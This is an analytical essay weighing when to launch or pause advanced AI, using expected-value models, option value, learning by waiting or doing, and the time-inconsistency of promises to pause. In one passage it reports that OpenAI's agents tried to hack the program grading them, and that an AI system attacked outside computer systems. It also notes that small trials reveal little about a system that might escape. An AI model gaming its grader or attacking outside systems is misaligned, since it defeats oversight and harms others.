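In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom took the impersonal view that he set aside in 2026. He estimated that the stars of our local supercluster could support about 10^23 people, so that each second of delay in settling them loses about 10^14 potential lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying, because galaxies last for billions of years. Even a long delay therefore loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction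 by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years.

The argument supports a pause but counts against a permanent stop. A civilisation that waits can still have nearly all of its potential future, but it would lose most of that future if it never developed the technology needed to settle space, much as it would if it went extinct.

Under ordinary assumptions, the two moral views lead to opposite conclusions. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built that year would carry a 50 percent risk, and that each year of research on AI alignment would lower the risk by about one percentage point. By Bostrom's simple rule, waiting a year at that risk benefits the average living person only if it lowers the risk by more than 1.25 points, so launching immediately is better.

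For someone who only wants humanity to survive, the downside of waiting is the chance that something other than AI destroys it first. McAleese puts the risk from asteroids and other natural disasters at about 0.0001 percentage points a year. Man-made dangers add more. Growiec and Prettner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the risk of extinction by 2100 is about one in six, with AI accounting for 10 percentage points. The other risks add up to less than a tenth of a point a year. With safety research lowering the risk from AI by a full point a year, this person should wait.

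People who reject Bostrom's weighting of the future argue that someone who never exists has lost nothing. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On this view, a long delay deprives everyone now alive of a possible cure for ageing for the sake of people who would not be wronged if they were never created. The view also has the awkward consequence that extinction is no worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time.

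Another reply is that future people count, but there probably won't be so many of them. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that if humanity keeps facing high risks from other sources, its expected future is short, so preventing any one catastrophe is worth less. For example, if the risk of extinction were 0.1 percent a year, humanity could expect to survive about another thousand years. Reducing the risk from the system by one percentage point would then be worth about ten years of delay rather than ten million.

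In Jones's model, giving the future much more weight lowers the risk worth taking for infinite wealth from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, at a *γ* of 2. But if the AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. His planner must either launch the AI or never launch it, and so cannot secure those benefits by waiting. Concern for future people can therefore favour even a dangerous launch if the alternative is a permanent stop, although it favours a pause over an immediate launch.

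### Estimates that look too good

These calculations use the estimated benefits without correcting them, but when someone has chosen an option because it looked best, its estimate is probably too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006. They imagined three options that are all worth zero, and an analyst who estimates each with a random error whose standard deviation, or typical size, is 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to fall short of its estimate by that amount.

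The disappointment shrinks when one option really is much better than the others. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports a disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The first figure is more than twice the one in the original paper, which contained a simulation error.

Their remedy is to start from what such options are usually worth and to move towards the new estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. Suppose that comparable projects are worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. An analyst estimates that a new project is worth 100, with an error whose standard deviation is 30. The weight that the estimate deserves is the variance among projects divided by the sum of the two variances:

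*10² / (10² + 30²) = 0.1*

The corrected value is 10 + 0.1 × (100 − 10), or 19.

Such a correction can reverse a decision. In the earlier example of a launch with a 10 percent risk of losing 500, cutting the benefit from 100 to 19 lowers the expected value from 40 to about −33.

The size of the correction depends on the starting assumption. If comparable projects had a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10, the corrected value would be 55. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes Smith and Winkler's method as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses a group of similar cases to estimate what is normal. No such group exists for superintelligence. People who compare it with earlier technologies will shrink the promised benefits a great deal, much more than people who think it is unlike anything before.

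The same correction applies to extreme estimates of risk. Growiec and Prettner list published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe ranging from below 0.01 percent to above 95 percent. If 5 percent is a reasonable starting point and any single estimate deserves a fifth of the weight, averaging the logarithms of the odds lowers an estimate of 90 percent to about 13 percent and raises one of 0.01 percent to about 1.5 percent.

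Anyone who discounts the promised benefits should therefore discount the feared risk too. In the launch example, if the corrected risk were 3 percent instead of 10, the expected value would be positive again, at about 3, even with a benefit of only 19.

### When the risk argument itself is wrong

A risk estimate can also fail because the reasoning behind it is mistaken. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance on condition that its argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

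*P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)*

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

Ord and colleagues think flaws are probably more common than that. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors. An error in a risk argument's background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculations can make the argument fail.

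For AI, this matters most to people who consider the danger negligible. Suppose someone argues that the risk is 0.01 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that the argument fails, in which case the risk would be 5 percent. The overall risk is then about 0.5 percent, fifty times the original estimate. A developer who wants to show that a system is very safe therefore needs a second argument that does not rest on the same assumptions, so that the case for safety fails only if both arguments do.

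Near-certain predictions of disaster come down for the same reason. If an argument for a 99 percent risk has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 10 percent in that case, the overall risk is about 72 percent. Estimates in the middle of the range change much less, because a flaw in the argument could mean the true risk is higher or lower.

### Unequal shares of gain and loss

The planners in these models want what is best for everyone. Suppose instead that the decision belongs to a developer who would keep 20 percent of the gain from a launch and bear 1 percent of the loss from a catastrophe. If the total gain is 100 and the total loss is 500, society should accept a risk of up to about 17 percent. The developer would gain 20 or lose 5, and so gains on average at any risk below 80 percent. If the total loss is 2,000, the limits fall to about 5 percent for society and 50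 percent for the developer.

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it bears only a small share of a very large loss. Its leaders would die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, but selfish leaders would weigh only their own deaths against the wealth and influence they would gain from success. Jones writes that AI companies' actions have huge effects on other people, and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, adds that AI executives who worry about moving too fast still have powerful incentives not to slow down.

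Decision-makers may also differ from the public in their attitude to risk. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the choice, and infer from these leaders' public appearances and careers that they are unusually willing to gamble. This evidence is thin, and in Jones's model wealth should make them more careful. When *γ* is 2, a person who consumes ten times the average has a *v* of 69 instead of 6, and should refuse gambles that an average person would take. Poorer people have more to gain from growth and should accept more risk, provided that the growth reaches them.

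Unequal stakes can also make someone too cautious. An official might bear 20 percent of the loss from a catastrophe, through blame and a ruined career, but receive only 1 percent of the benefits of a success. With the same gain of 100 and loss of 500, this official would refuse any risk of catastrophe above about 1 percent.

### The assumptions side by side

The table lists the main assumptions and the direction in which each one moves the decision.

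| Assumption | Direction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wealth quickly loses value | Against launching | Jones's limit for 10 percent growth falls from 35 to 4.9 percent as *γ* rises from about 1 to 2 |
| AI also halves mortality | For launching | At a *γ* of 2, the limit rises from 4.9 to 29 percent |
| A year of life is worth far more than a year's consumption | Against launching | Growiec and Prettner's limit is 0.28 percent, but about 16 percent with Jones's value of life |
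| Only existing people count | For launching sooner | At 50 percent risk, a year's wait costs 1.25 points |
| Future people count, and waiting preserves the benefits | For a pause | One point of risk is worth ten million years of delay |
| Future people count, and the alternative is never launching | Either way | For infinite wealth, the limit is 3.1 percent without longer lives and 91 percent with them |
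| The estimate of the benefits is unreliable | Against launching | An estimate of 100 shrinks to 19 |
| A very high risk estimate is unreliable | For launching | An estimate of 90 percent shrinks to 13 percent |
| The argument for a very low risk may be wrong | Against launching | A risk of 0.01 percent becomes 0.5 percent |
| The decision-maker keeps much of the gain and bears little of the loss | For launching | The limit rises from 17 to 80 percent |
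| The decision-maker bears much of the loss and receives little of the gain | Against launching | The limit falls from 17 to 1 percent |

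## The value of waiting when a mistake cannot be undone

A simple comparison of expected values can mislead, even when every number is right, if one choice is irreversible and better information is coming. It omits an advantage of the reversible choice, which is that the decision-maker can still act on the new information. Economists call the value of this flexibility option value.

### A pause that reveals the truth

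Suppose a system is worth 100 if it is safe and −300 if it is dangerous, and the probability of danger is 20 percent. Nobody can recall it after the launch. Launching now has an expected value of

*0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20*

Never launching is worth 0, so someone who considers only these two options should launch.

A third option is a pause that reduces the benefit by 10 percent and reveals whether the system is dangerous. The decision-maker then either launches a safe system and gets 90 or abandons a dangerous one and gets nothing. The expected value of pausing is 0.8 × 90, or 72, which is 52 more than that of launching at once. This is because pausing avoids an expected loss of 60 and lowers the expected benefit by 8. The decision-maker has the same beliefs as before and no special aversion to risk.

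Real tests miss things. If the test catches only a share *d* of dangerous systems, the pause is worth

*72 − 60 × (1 − d)*

This is more than 20 if *d* is above 8/60, or about 0.13, so even a test that misses 85 percent of dangerous systems is worth a pause. False alarms raise the bar. If the test also rejects a tenth of safe systems, it has to catch slightly more than a quarter of the dangerous ones. (The safety tests in Bostrom's model are valuable for the same reason, since a bad result can still change the launch date.)

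### Forests, factories and options

The idea comes from disputes about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can be a reason to restrict a project. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their expected values make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are neutral about risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admitted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had made the same substitution.

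The result rests on a simple inequality. Choosing after the facts are in gives, on average, at least as much as choosing beforehand:

*E[max(launch, abandon)] ≥ max(E[launch], E[abandon])*

Here *E* is the expected value. In the example, the left side is 72. The right side is 12, the value of pausing, learning nothing and launching anyway. Arrow and Fisher named the difference, here 60, quasi-option value. It cannot be negative.

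*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) applied similar reasoning to companies, comparing an investment opportunity to a financial option, which gives its holder the right but not the obligation to buy something later. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gave a standard example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year, which sells for $100. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a 10 percent interest rate, building now is worth $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. But if the factory cost less than $642, the company should build immediately, because the year's lost revenue would exceed the benefit of waiting. Fisher showed that this theory and the environmental one are formally equivalent.

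None of these economists held that people should always wait. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, but that the decision still depends on weighing those benefits against the costs. The economist A. Myrick Freeman later questioned whether quasi-option value was always positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had confused it with the net advantage of waiting, which can be negative. In the example, quasi-option value is 60 and the net advantage of waiting is 52.

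Fisher and Hanemann agreed with Freeman that quasi-option value results from a properly built analysis and shouldn't be added separately. If a supporter of a pause has already counted the later decision, as in the figure of 72, they can't add extra value for flexibility.

The proofs from 1974 cover all-or-nothing choices and cases where benefits rise in proportion to the project's scale. The conclusion can fail when people can choose any scale and benefits are not proportional to it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the conclusion holds more widely than most economists had recognised, but fails if people strongly dislike shifting consumption from one period to another.

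### When the benefit is ten times larger

If the benefit of a safe system rises from 100 to 1,000 and nothing else changes, launching now has an expected value of 740 and the same pause has an expected value of 720, so launching is better. The information still prevents an expected loss of 60, but the delay, which reduces the benefit by 10 percent, now lowers the expected value by 80. The two options are equal when the benefit is 750.

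However, this pause only lets the decision-maker find out whether to abandon the system. If it also gives engineers time to repair a dangerous one, every outcome is worth 900, and pausing is worth 160 more than launching. Even if some repairs fail, pausing is better at a benefit of 1,000 as long as more than one dangerous system in nine can be repaired. If repairs succeed at least 45 percent of the time, pausing is better however large the benefit is.

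| Choice | Benefit 100, loss 300 | Benefit 1,000, loss 300 | Benefit 1,000, loss 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 20 | 740 | 200 |
| Pause and learn nothing | 12 | 660 | 120 |
| Pause and learn the truth | 72 | 720 | 720 |
| Pause, learn the truth and repair | 90 | 900 | 900 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A huge benefit is therefore a strong argument against a pause that forfeits it, but a much weaker one against a pause that postpones it. If the benefit is 1,000, abandoning a dangerous system loses 900 that a repair would have saved. If pausing reduced the benefit by less than 7.5 percent, it would be better than launching even if no repairs were made.

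The last column drops the assumption, which favours launching, that a system can become ten times more useful without becoming more dangerous. If the loss also grows tenfold, pausing is better by a wide margin.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) also accounts for repair. In its extended model, a harmful technology can become safe as researchers and governments find remedies, but wider existing use may slow this process and never speeds it up. Waiting therefore provides both information and time for repairs. The paper's main proposal, a limit on how fast a developer may scale up, needs separate treatment.

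### When waiting has no option value

The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more as the three conditions for quasi-option value. Without a chance to learn more, the pause in the example is worth only 12, and launching is better. The same is true if the decision-maker would launch regardless of what they learned.

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on an online forum, adds that delay can be worthwhile even without new information if the action will have better results later, for example because the system has been repaired.

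Pausing can also be irreversible. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. People die during a pause, about 2.5 percent a year in Bostrom's simple model. If those deaths were the only harm from delay, a pause of up to about three years would still be better than launching in the example with a benefit of 1,000 and a loss of 300.

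Losing a lead can also be irreversible. Pindyck notes that a company may have to invest quickly to keep out a competitor, so it can't wait for information. Suppose a pause brings some chance of losing the opportunity permanently. With a benefit of 100, the pause that reveals the truth remains worthwhile unless that chance exceeds 72 percent. With a benefit of 1,000, even the pause that allows repairs stops being worthwhile at about 18 percent. When the benefit is large, the value of a pause therefore depends much more on the chance of losing the opportunity than on the losses from a short delay.

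### Learning by waiting

In the worked example, information arrives while the system is paused. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning because it doesn't depend on going ahead. Biologists, for example, can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without anyone felling the trees, whereas an oil company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often the more relevant case for environmental decisions.

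Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this assumption to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Their planner decides when each sector of the economy should switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have a disastrous use. If it does, the sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to its capability, and some of them can't switch back. The planner learns about the danger only as time passes without a disaster.

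If the initial probability that a disaster will ever come is *μ*, and disasters that are coming arrive at a rate *λ* per year, the probability after *t* quiet years is

*μe^(−λt) / (μe^(−λt) + 1 − μ)*

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, *μ* is 20 percent and *λ* is 0.05, so the average wait for a disaster is 20 years. At this rate, years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety. After 20 of them, the initial 20 percent probability has fallen only to about 8 percent.

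A sector should switch to the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster, so the least vulnerable sectors should switch first. In the example, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 4 percent, half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and the yearly damage in a sector is between one and five times its output. The table applies the formula to two growth rates for the new technology.

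| Years without a disaster | Probability that one will come | Sectors that have switched, at 2.6% growth | Sectors that have switched, at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | none | none |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | all | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | all | all |

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner adopts the technology slowly at first, then speeds up once fairly sure that no disaster is coming. After the early years, a technology that improves faster is adopted more slowly, because it does more damage if it goes wrong and because faster growth puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, which a short delay hardly affects. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the total benefit becomes almost infinite and the best level of adoption falls to zero, because the planner has so much to gain later that avoiding irreversible damage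 takes precedence over everything else.

This takes the reasoning in the worked example to its limit and depends on the same assumptions. The damage must be large, because in sectors where it is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth means more adoption. The benefits must also still be there for someone to enjoy after the delay. A planner who, like Bostrom's, counted only people alive today would consider a delay of 40 to 60 years a great loss, since a large share of them would be dead by then.

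The most doubtful assumption is that the danger becomes known whether or not anyone uses the technology. In the model, a disaster can occur before any sector has adopted the technology, in which case everyone learns of it and nobody is hurt. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also admit that society might learn from early adoption, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

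### Learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a real harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so the harm cannot be discovered without some adoption and is certain to be discovered if everyone adopts.

When adoption is reversible, the chance to learn from it is a reason to move faster. In the worked example, each period yields 100 if AI is safe and −300 if it is harmful, so someone who ignores learning should refuse once the probability of harm exceeds 25 percent. At 30 percent, the first period has an expected value of −20. But the planner learns in that period whether AI is safe and keeps it in the second only if it is, which is worth 70 on average. If the second period counts 90 percent as much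 as the first, the total is −20 + 0.9 × 70, or 43. Full adoption then has a positive expected value at any probability of harm up to about 39 percent.

When adoption is irreversible, learning by doing pulls in both directions. More adoption produces more information but leaves the planner stuck with more of the damage. At a 20 percent probability of harm, a planner who couldn't learn would adopt AI everywhere at once, and one who can should begin with about 69 percent of the economy. At 28 percent, a planner who couldn't learn would refuse, and one who can should begin with about 42 percent. (The formula printed in Gans's manuscript for these shares doesn't follow from the payoff it is supposed to maximise, so the figures come from the payoff itself.)

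Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, where information comes at a fixed rate regardless of adoption, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The table shows how each kind of learning affects first-period adoption. Here, an optimist is someone who would adopt AI based on its expected value today, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| Source of information | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
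|---|---|---|
| Real-world use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, often faster for a pessimist |
| Laboratory or time alone | No effect | Slower for an optimist, no effect for a pessimist |

The two papers therefore agree that an optimist should wait when adoption is irreversible and information comes with time. They disagree about where the information comes from, which is a factual question with different answers for different harms. Gans thinks laboratories can find a system's direct effects but not the effects of people adapting to it. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change behaviour once millions of people use it.

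Gans considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can observe and respond to. A catastrophe is different if the event that reveals the danger is also the irreversible loss. Suppose that, during the pause in the worked example, the developer runs the system at a twentieth of its full scale and learns whether it is dangerous. If the damage is also a twentieth as large, a dangerous system causes a loss of 15, and the plan is worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 15, or 69. If a dangerous system can do its full damage from a small trial, the plan is worth 12, no more than a pause in which the developer learns nothing. A small trial is therefore a good way to learn about a system only if the system can do little damage during the trial, which makes it a bad way to learn about one that might escape.

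A good safety record can also mislead. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) analyse a developer who learns privately while scaling up a technology and doesn't bear all of its harms. When those harms are rare and extreme, each period without a disaster makes the developer slightly more optimistic, which may be just enough for them to continue even though a regulator with the same information would stop.

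### What the 2023 pause was for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from March 2023, called on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the idea had made little sense at the time because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models about what can go wrong, so extra time is now valuable.

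In the terms of this debate, Amodei is saying that learning by waiting had little value until learning by doing had produced something worth studying. The attack on outside computer systems that he described, which helped change his mind, is an example. OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Developers learned about a serious kind of misalignment from a system too weak to do much harm with it, which is the favourable case for learning by doing.

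Supporters of the letter had an answer to his question, which was that developers and independent experts should write shared safety protocols for designing advanced AI, audited by outside experts. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not cover all AI research or the use of systems already on the market, so people could keep learning from existing models. Peter Stone, a computer scientist who signed the letter, used that argument in the institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), where he said it was worth getting some experience of how people used and misused these systems before racing to build the next one.

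The institute also had a list of work for governments. As Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI report*, summarised it, the recommendations were to:

- require outside audits and certification;
- regulate access to computing power;
- set up national AI agencies;
- make someone liable for harm caused by AI;
- prevent and track leaks of models;
- pay for more technical safety research;
- develop standards for AI-generated content.

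Amodei's comparison with bacteria applies mainly to the technical research on this list. A government can set up an agency or write a liability law without a deceptive model to study. Such work is more like the repairs in the worked example than the test, because it could make a later launch safer even if nobody learned anything new about the models. However, a six-month pause would have left very little time for it, and no such pause took place. In May 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) complained that there had been no hint of a pause.

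Amodei's claim is plausible for alignment research, but he runs one of the companies that the letter asked to stop. His argument could also be used to postpone a pause indefinitely, because a more capable model will usually be more informative than the present one. Fisher and Hanemann's question about how much development it takes to get the information applies to AI as well as to land. A developer who answers it only afterwards may already have built the system whose risk was the reason to wait.

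## Why a promise to pause is hard to keep

A promised pause produces useful information only if the developer carries it out. A developer who promises to pause later may find, when the time comes, that continuing looks better. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer looks best when it has to be carried out.

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build houses. Once the houses are there, the government's best option is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this and build, and army engineers then put up the levees. Similarly, the promise of a patent encourages people to invent, but once the invention exists, society would gain most by letting everyone copy it.

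In these examples, the government considers all the later consequences at every step and picks the best option. But its policy on levees also affects people's earlier decision to build houses, and by the time the government has to choose, it can no longer change that decision. Kydland and Prescott found the same problem in monetary policy. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when prices rise faster than people expected. A policymaker who decides afresh each time is tempted to create this surprise inflation. People learn to expect it, so the country ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment. A fixed rule, such as a law against building on the flood plain, can produce better results than deciding afresh each time.

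A company can benefit from a promise to pause before the pause is due if other people rely on the promise. Engineers may join the company because of it, and officials may put off regulating the company. By the time the pause is due, the company already has these benefits, and it gains nothing more from the engineers or officials by pausing.

### Binding oneself in advance

People also break promises that nobody else relied on. In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, Schelling (1978) described smokers who carry no cigarettes of their own and dieters who have their jaws wired shut. Each behaves like two people competing for control, and the one who wants to smoke or eat needs to win only occasionally. The remedy is precommitment, which means restricting one's later choices in advance because one expects to be tempted.

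The classic case is Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to resist if he tried to get free. Schelling (1980) quotes Homer's passage at the start of *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, an essay on why people fail to keep New Year's resolutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) notes that the social theorist Jon Elster, among others, has analysed the story.

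A promise to oneself is hard to keep because no one else can enforce it, which is why Odysseus needed his crew to keep him tied to the mast. According to a review in Partisan Review (1984), Schelling observed that the law generally doesn't enforce such promises. For example, nobody can make a binding agreement to be locked up on a "fat farm" against their later will. A company that publishes a promise to pause but keeps the right to rewrite it is in much the same position.

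### When the benefit grows tenfold

The option-value example in the previous section shows how a sincere promise can fail. With a 20 percent chance of losing 300, and a pause that reveals the truth but repairs nothing, launching is worth 0.8*B* − 60 and pausing 0.72*B*, where *B* is the benefit. Pausing is better if

*0.08 × B < 60*, or *B < 750*

Suppose a developer who expects a benefit of 100 promises to pause if the safety team ever puts the danger at 20 percent. Pausing would then be better than launching by 52, so the promise is sincere. A year later the team reports that level of danger, but the developer now expects a benefit of 1,000. Launching is now better by 20, so the developer breaks the promise and launches. A promise to pause at a set level of danger can therefore fail when the perceived benefit is largest.

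The break-even benefit is always two and a half times the loss, so the trigger fails only when people's estimate of the benefit rises much faster than their estimate of the loss.

### Is breaking the promise a mistake?

Whether a developer should break a promise to pause when its estimate of the benefits rises depends on why the estimate rose. If the developer has learned something real, such as that the system can cure a common disease, launching is the right choice even by the standards they had when they made the promise, because they would have written in an exception if they had thought of it.

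Such an exception adds little value. Suppose that when the developer made the promise, it saw a 10 percent chance that the benefit would turn out to be 1,000 and a 90 percent chance that it would stay at 100. A promise to pause whatever happens is then worth 136.8. An exception for benefits above 750, applied honestly, raises this to 138.8, while launching in every case is worth only 92. Most of the value comes from pausing when the benefit stays at 100, and keeping the promise when the benefit is 1,000 loses only 20.

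If the developer expected a benefit of 1,000 from the start, the arrival of that benefit doesn't excuse breaking the promise to pause. They either made the promise in bad faith or counted on something other than their own judgment to make them keep it.

The new estimate may also be wishful, since the people who produce it may want to launch. Suppose the true benefit is either 1,000, as estimated, or still 100. Launching by mistake is then 52 worse than pausing, and pausing by mistake is 20 worse than launching, so the developer should launch only if they are more than 72 percent sure of the new figure. Smith and Winkler's correction for estimates that look too good would often leave them less sure than that.

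A developer can also be tempted to break the promise without misjudging anything. Experiments reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia suggest that people and animals often prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one while both are distant, but switch to the smaller one when it is near. The last column of the table shows how the pause looks to a developer who, when deciding, gives whatever follows the pause only 90 percent of its proper weight.

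| Benefit | Launch now | Pause | Pause, as the tempted developer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 72 | 64.8 |
| 300 | 180 | 216 | 194.4 |
| 500 | 340 | 360 | 324 |
| 750 | 540 | 540 | 486 |
| 1,000 | 740 | 720 | 648 |

This mild impatience lowers the break-even benefit from 750 to about 395. If the benefit falls between those two figures, the developer launches, even though pausing is better by the standards they had when they promised.

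### Three ways to follow a plan

Philosophers distinguish three ways of dealing with such a temptation. A myopic chooser decides afresh each time, so with a benefit of 500, a myopic developer launches and gets 340. A sophisticated chooser foresees the temptation and gives up some value to prevent it. If the developer gives up 5 this way, it pauses and gets 355. A resolute chooser adopts the plan and sticks to it, which gives the full 360.

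Edward McClennen, the philosopher who defended resolute choice, pointed to this saving as an advantage. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), he also set out the main objection, which is that people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out, because when the moment comes they will choose as if they had never planned anything. If so, the developer who meant to be resolute would launch and get 340, like the myopic one.

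In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), Kavka uses a story to test whether people can sincerely intend to do something they will have no reason to do. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner detects the intention, the money arrives in the morning, and the person is then free not to drink.

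Most people would accept a day of illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon the money is either in the account or not, and drinking the toxin cannot change that. Anyone who understands this at midnight expects not to drink, and so cannot intend to. Forming the intention at midnight and planning to drop it in the morning doesn't help, because a person with that plan does not intend to drink. Kavka concluded that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe.

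A developer who expects a benefit of 100 can therefore sincerely promise to pause, because pausing will be the better choice when the time comes. One who already expects 1,000 is like the person offered the toxin. The promise may win trust today, but keeping it later, when that trust is no longer needed, will leave the developer 20 worse off. On Kavka's view, this developer can't sincerely intend to keep the promise. But the public has no brain scanner, so it may reward an insincere promise as generously as a sincere one. Kavka's billionaire forbids outside incentives, such as a contract to give away one's fortune if one doesn't drink the toxin, but a developer is free to arrange them.

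Even if people can keep such resolutions, doing so may be irrational, since the resolute person knowingly takes the worse option. McClennen and David Gauthier replied that we should judge a person's way of deciding rather than each act separately. Someone who sticks to a plan worth adopting is ill for a day but gets the million, which someone who always picks the best act at the time never gets. Gauthier and McClennen accept that the rational person then drinks the toxin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers do not generally agree, and some find this conclusion completely counter-intuitive.

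Michael Bratman has a more modest view, which fits promises to pause better. He thinks we should stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it, and consider how we will see our choice once the plan is over. A developer who launches out of impatience when the benefit is 500 will later regret it by their own standards. One who has good evidence that the benefit is 1,000 has found something wrong with the plan. It is therefore reasonable to keep to a pause when tempted to break it, but not when there is good new evidence for launching. This is hard to apply because wishful developers will believe they have such evidence.

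The temptation to continue can also come in steps too small to notice. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to a device with 1,001 settings, each delivering slightly more electric current than the one before. Every week he is offered $10,000 to move up one setting, but he can never permanently go back. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each step seems worth taking, and he ends up in agony that no amount of money would make up for. A developer who makes a system more capable little by little may similarly find that no single step is dangerous enough to justify a pause.

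Setting a trigger for the pause in advance, at a definite level, would solve this problem. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman object that a person doesn't need a fixed stopping point. Someone who surfs the web before writing a memo only has to stop in time to finish it. That works when people know roughly how much time they have, but AI developers don't know which step would be too late.

### A limit for the most extreme claims

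A developer who expects both temptation and real news wants to be bound in one case and free in the other. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out the best rule for someone in this position, a person who has to divide a sum of money between spending now, *c*, and saving, *k*. In advance, the person wants to maximise

*θ × U(c) + W(k)*

A person divides money between spending, *c*, and saving, *k*, whose values are *U(c)* and *W(k)*. How badly the person needs money when the time comes is *θ*, which nobody else can observe. At that point the person gives saving less weight and maximises *θ × U(c) + β × W(k)*, where *β* is less than 1. The problem is to decide beforehand which choices to rule out.

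Restricting future choices guards against temptation but limits how people can respond to news, so the best rule would allow every option if there were no temptation and only one plan if there were no news. Amador and colleagues proved that when people face both temptation and news, the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving. Under a condition that many common distributions of need satisfy, the rule needs nothing else, and people can choose freely above the minimum.

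A tempted person with need *θ* wants to spend as much as an untempted person with need *θ/β*. Suppose that needs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and that *β* is 0.9. A tempted person with a need of 1 then wants to spend as much as an untempted person with a need of 1.11. Some untempted people do have that need, so a rule that stopped the tempted person would stop them too. But a tempted person with a need above 1.8 wants to spend more than any untempted person would, so a rule can forbid that much spending without stopping anyone who is untempted.

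The best limit starts even lower, at the need *θ\** for which

*θ\*/β = the average need of everyone above θ\**

In this example *θ\** is about 1.64, and the 18 percent of people above it all get the same amount. The limit gets stricter as temptation grows, so if *β* were 0.5, it would apply to two thirds of people.

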